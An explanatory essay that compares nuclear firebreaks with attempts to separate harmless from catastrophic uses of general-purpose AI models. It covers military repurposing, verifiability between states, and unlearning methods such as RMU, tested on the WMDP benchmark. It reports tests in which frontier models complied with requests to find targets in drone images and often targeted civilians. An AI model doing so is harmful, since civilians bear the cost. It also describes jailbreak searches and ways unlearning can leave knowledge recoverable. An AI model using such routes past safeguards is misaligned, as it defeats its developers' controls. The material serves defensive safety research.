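# Can firebreaks between deployment domains be maintained for general-purpose AI models?

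## What a firebreak is, and what one would mean for an AI model

In escalation theory, the study of how small conflicts grow into large ones, a firebreak is a recognised line between kinds of weapon or kinds of use that stops a conflict from escalating past it. The word comes from forestry, where crews clear a strip of trees so that a fire reaching the gap runs out of fuel. Strategists apply it mainly to the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. States, including nuclear-armed ones, have fought many wars since August 1945, but nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in any of them.

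AI developers face a similar problem. A company can sell the same AI model to an accounting firm, a university biology department and a defence ministry. Nearly everything these customers do with it is harmless, but a few uses could contribute to deaths on a very large scale, and it is unclear whether anyone can draw a lasting line between those uses and the rest. Some people think no such line will last. Others think developers can draw one by changing what the model knows, or by controlling who may use it and for what. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) asks what the American experience with nuclear weapons can teach about today's emerging technologies in general. The useful part of that experience for AI models is the long argument among strategists about why the nuclear line held and whether they were right to trust it.

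### A difference in kind

Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the American military had until then existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (Watts, 2013), a study for a Washington defence think tank, traces the firebreak to this judgement. Conventional arms could still win wars and achieve political aims, but nuclear arms could not, especially once the Soviet Union had drawn roughly level.

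The term came later. Brodie (1965), in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, credited it to Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official who gave several speeches on the subject, the best known in Los Angeles in February 1963. A Hudson Institute compendium of the strategist Herman Kahn's writings reproduces Enthoven's definition of a firebreak as "a recognizable, qualitative distinction" that both combatants can see, and can agree on if they want to.

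In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the fullest explanation of why firebreaks are qualitative. He argued that enemies at war can seldom negotiate its limits in words. They bargain through what they do and refrain from doing, which leaves "little room for fine print", so they tend to settle on limits that each can expect the other to choose without being told, such as a river or a national border. "No nuclears" works very well as a limit, but "some nuclears" does not, because nothing distinguishes a limit of ten weapons from a limit of eleven, and a commander who may strike one especially valuable bridge will soon find a second target almost as compelling. Schelling thought the same reasoning helped to explain why neither side used gas on the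 battlefields of the Second World War.

Weapons can differ in kind without differing in destructive power. By the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, and Schelling builds on this fact in his Nobel lecture of December 2005. If using a small nuclear weapon still counts as a graver step than using a conventional bomb that does more damage, then the line rests on a shared expectation that everyone will treat nuclear weapons as different. That expectation is tied to a clear physical distinction, though, since a device either releases nuclear energy or does not.

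Schelling also noticed how much trouble people took to preserve the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives. In the 1970s engineers proposed using nuclear charges to blast canals and harbours, and generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Arms controllers dismissed the power scheme almost without argument because they feared that useful explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions in general. Schelling had already argued in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling (1980) is the later edition), that a government that wanted to erode the distinction could begin with "nuclear dynamite" for earth-moving projects in poor countries.

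Herman Kahn saw the nuclear line as one of several firebreaks. In 1960, according to Prospect, Kahn wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. Five years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, Kahn published a book that described escalation as a ladder. The Harvard Crimson (1965), reviewing the book, counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds, from an "ostensible crisis" that neither side takes seriously up to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Kahn used the ladder to show that many nearly continuous paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war, and that nobody has to follow any of them to the end. A firebreak is a place on the ladder where the next step plainly differs in kind from the last one. Some of the firebreaks Kahn saw were inside nuclear war itself, such as a mutual rule against attacking cities.

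Kahn rated the line between using and not using nuclear weapons above all the others because it was clear, easy to define, low on the scale of violence, and supported by convention and emotion. But he believed that two or three uses would leave it too weak to restrain anyone in an intense dispute, and he thought runaway escalation was more likely at the second or third use than at the first. The line would also be hard to rebuild, because the world has no legislature to set new rules when an old custom breaks.

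### How the nuclear line has fared

As early as 1953, the Eisenhower administration wanted to erase the line between atomic and other weapons. On February 11 of that year, with the Korean War in stalemate, President Eisenhower told the National Security Council that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons on the area around Kaesong, where communist forces were massing in a sanctuary left over from armistice talks. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down "this false distinction", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Seven weeks later, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" would somehow have to be destroyed, though Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb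 for the present, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

They did not succeed. That autumn the president approved a policy paper under which the United States would treat nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions, but Schelling took this for rhetoric: "Taboos are not easily dispelled by pronouncing them extinct." The taboo was not the only reason for the early restraint. Brodie attributed American non-use in Korea mostly to circumstances: the stockpile was small, planners underrated what the bombs would do to targets such as bridges, and the Pentagon suspected that Korea was a feint and wanted to save its bombs for Europe. Allies also objected. When President Truman let slip that the government had been considering the bomb, the British prime minister flew to Washington to argue against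 it. Luck and scarcity thus helped keep the bomb from being used in Korea, and the years of non-use later became a reason in themselves for restraint. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "nineteen peril-filled years" and called any use of the bomb a political decision of the highest order.

The Kennedy administration tried to widen the gap. Its policy of "flexible response" was meant to spare a president the choice between giving way to a Soviet advance and starting a nuclear war. According to Watts, the administration added five army divisions to the existing eleven and five tactical air wings to the existing sixteen, and almost doubled purchases of conventional weapons and ammunition. But by the early 1960s the United States had also deployed thousands of "tactical" nuclear weapons in Europe, including the Davy Crockett, a recoilless gun with a nuclear round, and had put them into ordinary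 combat units. NATO accepted flexible response only in late 1967, in a version that assumed possible nuclear use at every level of response to a conventional attack. Watts quotes Francis Gavin's 2001 conclusion that American strategy did not come to rely less on nuclear escalation in the 1960s.

Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but their government spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in any war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling read this spending as tacit acceptance of the line between conventional and nuclear war. What a party builds may therefore be better evidence of where its firebreak lies than its public statements.

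Brodie criticized the idea but accepted part of it. He wrote that calling the atomic bomb just another weapon had always been "flagrantly insensitive". But he objected to strategists who relied on "a mechanical barrier" to stop escalation and paid too little attention to what the opponents wanted and feared. Such a barrier works only if the enemy believes in it about as firmly as its proponents do. People who trust the barrier may also allow themselves more violence below it. Brodie thought the Soviets had backed down so fast over Cuba because they regarded any shooting as extremely dangerous. If they had shared the American faith in firebreaks, they might have held out longer. The same worry applies to AI, because a company that trusts its safeguards may release a more capable model than it otherwise would.

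Some evidence suggests that the inhibition was real among the people who would have had to overcome it. A participant in early crisis games told WGBH that the first one concentrated on the headquarters of the American bomber force, because its designers assumed that the war would go nuclear almost at once. The participant said that after many games, hardly anything had happened there. Players risk nothing, though, and it is hard to say whether that makes them more or less cautious than real commanders.

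Watts described firebreaks in terms of width. A firebreak is "wide", or robust, when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so the threshold for use is high and the taboo is strong. It is narrow when they can imagine circumstances in which using a nuclear weapon would be sensible. Each country therefore has its own firebreak, and rivals have to guess how wide it is. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) examines this problem for conventional strikes on a great power's home territory.

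Watts argued that the firebreak was narrowing in Russia, Pakistan, India and Iran, and possibly in China. His clearest example was Russian doctrine, which envisaged a few very low-yield nuclear strikes to "de-escalate" a conventional war. He thought it increasingly possible that someone would use a nuclear weapon within ten or twenty years. No one has in the thirteen years since. This is mild evidence against his forecast but hardly any against his claim that the firebreak was narrowing, because its width depends on what leaders are willing to do, which outsiders can only infer until someone acts. Watts called some of the motives he attributed to leaders speculative.

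### Five conditions

These writers' arguments imply five conditions that a line must meet to work as a firebreak, though none of the writers lists them.

1. The two sides differ in kind. A weapon is nuclear or it is not, whereas a large bomb shades into a very large one.
2. A crossing can be seen. Nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion over a battlefield for something else, so each party knows whether the other has kept to the limit.
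3. No run of small steps leads across. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, feared it for this reason: commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, and the next step would then look smaller.
4. Those who could cross have reasons not to. Retaliation is the obvious one, but allied opinion and the value of an unbroken tradition have weighed as well.
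5. The line survives pressure. Someone will sooner or later have a strong motive to cross it or to argue it away, as Dulles did, and a line that holds only while nobody wants to cross it is doing no work.

The nuclear line marks a clear difference in kind and is easy to see. It is less secure against small steps, which is why its defenders opposed neutron bombs and the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals. Watts had doubts about the line because he thought some leaders were losing their reasons not to cross it.

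### Models, weights and domains

A general-purpose AI model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces more text or some other output. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which there are commonly hundreds of billions or more. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The model learns both French grammar and organic chemistry through this training, without a programmer writing in the rules of either. It holds both in the same set of weights, and nobody labels which weights do what.

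Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them, and a customer might use it to adapt that assistant to draft contracts. It takes far less computing power than the original training. The model's weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

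A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and serves many fields with the same weights. A deployment domain is a field of use for which someone offers the model, such as office work, biology, cyber defence or military planning. Domains are categories of customer and purpose, but the model receives only text and can't observe either directly. A drug developer and a poisoner can use exactly the same words to ask how a toxin binds to a receptor, and a correct answer helps them both. People in the field call such knowledge dual use.

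A firebreak would have to keep out catastrophic uses: biological or chemical weapons capable of mass casualties, large cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear concern is less that a model would help someone build a bomb than that its advice would sway a commander in a crisis. Researchers have already run language models through simulated crises. Fraud, spam and ordinary hacking are a different problem, though they can also do great harm.

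### One artefact on both sides

The most important difference between the nuclear case and AI models is that the nuclear firebreak restrains a decision to use a separate weapon. Even the Davy Crockett, which sat in the same battalion as the rifles and mortars, fired its own round, and a soldier could not turn a rifle into a nuclear weapon by aiming it differently. A general-purpose model has no such separation. The same weights would summarise an accountant's spreadsheet or answer a question about culturing a pathogen, depending only on the request.

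This makes the five conditions harder to meet for an AI model. A nuclear weapon is plainly different in kind, but with a model that difference has to be found in the content of a conversation or the purpose of the user. Dangerous exchanges are also harder to see because they look like any other traffic. The developer may be the only party able to notice them, and once the weights are public, even the developer cannot. A series of questions can move in small steps from a textbook account of a virus to a laboratory protocol, with no obvious place to stop. Defenders of the nuclear firebreak protected it by refusing even benign explosions, but an AI company cannot refuse benign uses because they are what it sells.

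The two firebreaks also differ in who must observe them. A handful of governments have kept the nuclear firebreak, and each could lose cities in a nuclear war and has decades of practice watching the others. An AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, most of them anonymous to one another, and a person who wants to cause a mass-casualty attack has no stake in preserving a tradition of restraint. Developers and governments do have such a stake, so the responsibility for maintaining the firebreak falls to them.

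The AI case is easier than the nuclear one in one respect, because engineers can build an actual barrier. Brodie complained that nuclear strategists were relying on a mechanical barrier where only beliefs and fears existed. For an AI model, an engineer can alter the weights or put a filter between the user and the model, and neither measure requires the consent of the person it is meant to stop. People can also test how well these barriers work, which they could never do with the nuclear line.

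Developers have four main methods. The first is to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model (unlearning) or leave the material out of the training data so that the model never learns it directly (data filtering). The second is to train separate versions of a general model for particular domains or classes of customer (fine-tuned variants). The third is to reserve certain capabilities for vetted users (access tiers). The fourth is to prohibit certain uses in a licence or use policy (contract limits), which depends on the developer being able to detect violations and respond to them.

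## The view that no line between domains will hold

Sceptics give three reasons for thinking that no line between harmless and catastrophic uses will last. They argue that a model's useful skills are too general to divide, that commercial models are already used for military work, and that outsiders cannot tell which side of the line a model is being used on. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

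### Useful skills are general skills

Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that a narrow AI system, such as one that drives a car, lacks the knowledge to be misused outside its domain. A general-purpose model does not have this protection and can be adapted to a new field with little effort. Hickey gives the example of military strategy, which requires strategic awareness, long-term planning and knowledge of warfare. Businesses also want strategic awareness and planning, so a developer could hardly remove those abilities without making the product much less useful.

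The argument from generality is that most of a model's value comes from skills that every domain uses, such as coding, planning and reading scientific papers. Anyone trying to build a weapon or attack a power grid would use the same skills, so a restriction strong enough to hinder them must also make the model less useful to everyone else.

Four of Hickey's colleagues at OpenAI support the first step. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect systems that plan, reason and coordinate to change the security landscape more than specialised military models will. They add that the boundary between the two is "increasingly blurring as specialized functions yield to more general systems," but they say this in their introduction and don't measure it. Their historical parallel is the marine chronometer, which was built for commercial navigation but soon let European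 navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

Cybersecurity fits the argument best, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the same help can serve both and concludes that refusing requests by topic is not good enough.

But the conclusion does not follow from the premises. A project that needs several ingredients fails if one is missing, and Hickey's example includes one, knowledge of warfare, that most businesses can do without. A developer could withhold that specialised knowledge and leave the general skills alone. The argument would be much stronger if a capable model could work out the specialised knowledge for itself, which researchers have begun to measure. For now, the argument shows that restrictions hinder legitimate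 users, probably a lot in cybersecurity and less in biology, where few of them need help making a pathogen more dangerous.

The best reply is that developers can restrict requests more finely than by topic. The cybersecurity framework, for example, assesses each request on several factors that affect whether the answer would help attackers more than defenders. There is also some evidence that military skill does not automatically come with general ability. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded the military AI company Smack Technologies, said that models like Claude could not do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large strike requires. However, Markoff sells a competing product, and general models have improved a good deal since that interview in March.

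### Commercial models already do military work

The repurposing argument is about how armed forces already use commercial models. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that the debate over dangerous AI has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a risk they call hypothetical, and has neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where militaries use AI now. A 2023 US executive order had the same gap. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Almost no model at the time reached these thresholds, so the order missed the military use of ordinary commercial models.

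Khlaaf and colleagues base their case on personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about civilians, which they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Armies and intelligence agencies want the same information to find and track people. Nobody can reliably remove it from a trained model, and keeping the weights secret does not protect it, because attackers can recover some training data from a model's answers alone. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models connect personal data to "automated weapons' target lists".

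In 2024 they had little direct evidence of this. Their main examples of harm were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems the Israeli military used in Gaza, and they acknowledged that none was a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model). For foundation models they relied largely on sales pitches, such as a defence contractor's advertisement for software that would write targeting reports from public sources.

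Evidence of military use is now much stronger. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Defense One reports that Claude played a role in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, though Pentagon officials would not confirm it. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), testers asked leading models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians.

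The claim about personal data is weaker. In the examples that Khlaaf and colleagues give, the user generally supplies the data. The contractor's software reads public reports. In another case, a language model inferred a stranger's name and job from web pages that a face-recognition service had found. A model trained on no personal data could do the same, so removing such data from training would protect privacy but would not prevent models from being used for targeting.

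In most of these cases the company had chosen to sell its model to the military, so they are little evidence of how strong a barrier would be if the company wanted one. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a harder case. Armies in Ukraine and elsewhere have used DJI's commercial drones on a massive scale, although DJI says it opposes any use of them as weapons. But DJI loses control of a drone when it sells it, which makes the drone a better analogy for an open-weight model than for one the company runs on its own servers. A company that hosts its model can still watch what customers do and cut them off.

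Repurposing can also happen without anyone deciding to build a weapon. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working alongside robot swarms, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. A line that people cross in such small steps is hard to defend, for the reason Schelling gave about "some nuclears".

Defenders of military use reply that there are lines inside the military too. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot, in tightly controlled parts of a classified system, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models on the department's GenAI.mil platform for combat.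 This is a reasonable answer to fears about autonomous weapons but a poor one to fears about advice, since a model that ranks targets can affect who dies without firing anything.

### Separate models for the military

Khlaaf and colleagues do not think every line will fail, and they suggest that governments may need to separate military models from commercial ones, partly to protect the military. Nobody can trace all the data and human labour that go into a commercial model, so an enemy could plant false material on websites that developers scrape, or corrupt the human ratings that shape the model's behaviour.

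They recommend that governments:

- treat personal information in training data as a national security risk;
- require a documented chain of development for every military AI system;
- assess whether anyone can build military-exclusive models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and better at protecting secrets;
- extend limits on the sale of personal data to the models trained on it;
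- restrict the collection and transfer of personal data for intelligence purposes.

They concede that military-exclusive models would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe their outputs might still extract data from them. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, sees another risk in shared models, because adversaries don't need to break into Pentagon systems if they can copy the public models that those systems are built on.

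So far, separating domains has mostly meant running a separate copy of the same model. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside a secure environment and does not use it for training, but the department's press release, quoted by Fortune (2026), promised "a familiar commercial experience". This arrangement protects secrets but does not separate military skills from civilian ones. Smack Technologies has raised $32 million to train models on combat data, and the Army has started its own programme, Project Aria. But Sherman Williams, who invests in such startups, told Defense One that the startups are largely adapting open-source models for classified settings. A military model made that way still depends on the untraceable data that worried Khlaaf and colleagues.

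Hardware may separate military from commercial models even where policy does not. Drones on a battlefield often cannot reach a data centre because the enemy jams the link. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that a model small enough to run on the drone avoids this problem but can do less. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that secret data will widen the separation, because national-security models will be trained on material that is not commercially available. However, it also describes the old boundary between commercial and defence AI as dissolving.

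Complete separation would protect an army from the weaknesses of commercial models, but even then those models would be just as useful to a private person planning an attack.

### What a rival can see

The invisibility argument concerns relations between states. A government deciding whether a rival is a threat needs to know what the rival is doing with its AI. Hickey borrows the term "distinguishability" from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to describe how easily other states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. When they cannot tell, they may mistake a harmless project for a hostile one and respond with hostility. Hickey rates distinguishability at each stage of a model's development and use.

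| What the rival examines | How easily it can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|
| Training data | Low, though fine-tuning data reveal more than general training data |
| Algorithms and weights | Very low, since developers keep them secret and the files are small and easy to move |
| Computing power | Low to medium, since satellites may detect large-scale training but not its purpose |
| The model's capabilities | Harder as models become more general, more expert in sensitive fields or less predictable |
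| Software and the information environment | Medium |
| Hardware the model is part of | High |
| Deployment | Easier if civilian and military versions specialise, harder if civilian advances carry over |

Hardware scores well because weapons are specialised. In Hickey's example, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of the Aegis missile-defence system in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles, so the United States could signal that its concern was Iran. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile might also be able to predict that of a long-range one, so deploying it would be less reassuring.

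Hickey also suggests thinking about how far civilian progress carries over to military use as a ratio, y/x, where an improvement of x per cent in civilian capabilities leads to an improvement of y per cent in military ones. If the ratio is close to 1, a rival must treat every commercial advance as a military one. Hickey judged the ratio low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for most military work. It has probably risen since, given the reports from Iran, but Hickey did not say how to measure the ratio.

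Vaynman and Volpe go further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. To check how a country uses its AI models, they would probably need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which would expose military and commercial secrets. States will therefore refuse the inspections that could make a limit credible.

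This is a strong argument about treaties, but it matters little for a company's control of its own model, because the company can read the requests even if the Chinese or US government cannot. The argument shows that a line between states is hard to verify and therefore weak as a firebreak, but not that such a line is impossible.

Sharing a cloud between civilian and military work is already a practical problem, because attackers have more trouble telling the two apart and civilians bear some of the risk. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) examines strikes on Amazon data centres and argues that commercial sites supporting military AI may sometimes be lawful targets.

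The best reply to Vaynman and Volpe's argument is their own point that governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to distinguish, although nobody had intended it. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable on purpose, by requiring it to carry digital watermarks and run on distinct hardware.

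The watermark is less convincing than the silo. It identifies a system as military only if the owner applies it, and catching an owner who leaves it off would take the kind of inspection that states refuse. Hickey's preferred remedy avoids some of this difficulty by limiting weapons platforms instead of models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took a similar approach by banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could count. But a cyberattack has no platform to count, and a biological attack may need nothing larger than a laboratory.

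### Costs and the pressure to relax

None of these arguments proves that a line is impossible, but together they support a forecast that lines will erode. If a restriction burdens legitimate users, companies and governments always have a reason to loosen it, and they have less reason to hold back if rivals cannot see them do so. Dasdan (2025) makes a version of this case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that lists "dual-use inseparability" among the reasons why AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Dasdan's main evidence is that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. However, no treaty limited those drones, so the example provides little evidence about whether an agreed limit would have held.

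The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows the pressure more clearly. Even during the dispute, senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The department planned to replace Anthropic's tools with other large language models, its chief AI officer said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

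Boulanin and colleagues are more hopeful. They think developers could prevent or reduce most of the risks from civilian AI by assessing them systematically and acting on the results. But smaller companies often told them that dual use was rarely a top priority, and reducing a risk is a lower standard than maintaining a firebreak. The sceptics' forecast would look much weaker if a developer could remove a dangerous ability while affecting ordinary users so little that hardly anyone wanted it back.

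## The view that the line can be drawn inside the model

Some researchers think developers can prevent a model from having a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model intact, either by removing hazardous knowledge from its weights or by keeping it from learning that knowledge in the first place. The most detailed work on this approach comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and Anthropic.

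Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, can still reach it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is inherently safer, because jailbreaking it gains an attacker nothing. Removing the knowledge also makes it unnecessary to distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner, because the model can't answer either.

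The argument is strongest for open-weight models. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* points out that suppressing knowledge has a chance of working only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies, but knowledge the model never learned is missing from every copy. This matters more as open models improve. *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind the post (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), puts them only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute said in a University of Oxford statement that the paper's model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since a model can learn almost anything from enough of the right text, though it may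 need a great deal of it.

Li and colleagues see unlearning as only one part of a solution. They accept that removing cybersecurity knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. For such fields, they suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

### How researchers measure what a model knows

Li and colleagues also built the test that most of this work relies on. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that about 1,270 concern biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

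The questions are only a proxy because a public test of weapon-making knowledge would teach people to make weapons. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues assumed that a model without this surrounding knowledge would also lack the dangerous knowledge itself. To check this, they used 122 biology questions they had withdrawn as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one small model.

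Researchers usually measure what a model has kept with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and college biology. An ideal method would lower the WMDP score to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, because building a weapon also takes the ability to put many steps together. Some of the test's answers can also be guessed from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model is never shown the options together, and researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

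### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. Li and colleagues took their forget sets from biology papers and from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used general Wikipedia text for the retain set because material closer to the hazardous subjects tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed.

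The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model's prediction errors grow:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $L_{\text{forget}}$ for the prediction error on the forget set, $\nabla_\theta$ for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. Raising this error also makes the model worse at harmless tasks, because they depend on the same weights. Researchers therefore usually train on the retain set at the same time. A common version, called gradient difference, minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$, where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the prediction error on the retain set.

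Negative preference optimisation is a gentler variant. Developers often train assistants on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Negative preference optimisation treats the forget set as rejected answers with no preferred counterparts. Training makes each answer less likely than it was under the original model, and the updates shrink once the answer has become unlikely, so they are less likely to damage the model as a whole.

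Li and colleagues introduced a method that works on the inside of the model, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token, or fragment of text, into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and holds the others in place. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

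$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - c\,u \right\|_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \right\|_2^2$$

- $x_f$ is text from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $x_r$ is text from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over that text, token by token.
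- $M_{\text{frozen}}$ gives the activations at one chosen layer of the original model, and $M_{\text{updated}}$ gives those at the same layer of the copy under training.
- $u$ is a random direction of length one, which the developer picks at the start and never changes, and $c$ sets how far to push along it.
- The double bars with the raised 2 stand for squared distance.
- $\alpha$ sets how much the retain part counts.

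The forget part of RMU's loss shrinks as every hazardous token comes to produce the same meaningless activations, which give the later layers no useful information. The retain part grows when harmless text produces different activations than it did before training. RMU takes little compute because training alters only three layers.

In an early version of the paper, the method instead steered the activations towards those of a model told that it was a novice in the subject. This cut Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it lost much more in virology and computer security. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, later tested RMU itself and found a similar drop in biology, from 62.8% to 32.1%.

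Li and colleagues also tested their claim about jailbreaks, using an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. The search made a 34-billion-weight model comply in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the same model was still producing gibberish at step 2,500, after more than seven hours. But they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude substitute for making it ignorant, and newer methods are designed to be more selective. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) introduces PINT, which removes only the statistical link between the model's final activations for hazardous text and the token that follows. The activations can still differ between passages, but they no longer help the model to continue the text. The paper includes a proof that RMU's forget loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper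 bound on the quantity that PINT minimises. Reducing RMU's loss to zero would therefore also remove the link, but only by making all the activations identical.

### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

A model can score 25% on WMDP either because the knowledge is gone from its weights or because the knowledge is still there but suppressed in its answers. The arguments about jailbreaks and open weights depend on the knowledge actually being removed, because an attacker may find a way around suppression.

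Pan and Wang found a simple way to tell the two apart. When a model gave a wrong answer, they told it so, ruled that option out and asked it to choose again from the other three. A model that knew nothing would then be right a third of the time. In a separate trial they told the model that it was wrong but left it free to repeat itself. Their results for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the biology questions were:

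| Version of the model | Right first time (chance 25%) | Right on the second try after a miss (chance 33%) | Changed its answer when told it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 48.9% | 99.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% | 58.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 24.9% | 60.3% | 98.6% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% | 17.6% |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation had left much of the knowledge in place. Models trained with these methods did better than the original on the second try because the original had missed only the hard questions. RMU looks far more effective, with accuracy close to chance. But the RMU model usually repeated its wrong answer when allowed to, and Pan and Wang suspect that RMU had made the model inflexible more than it had removed the knowledge.

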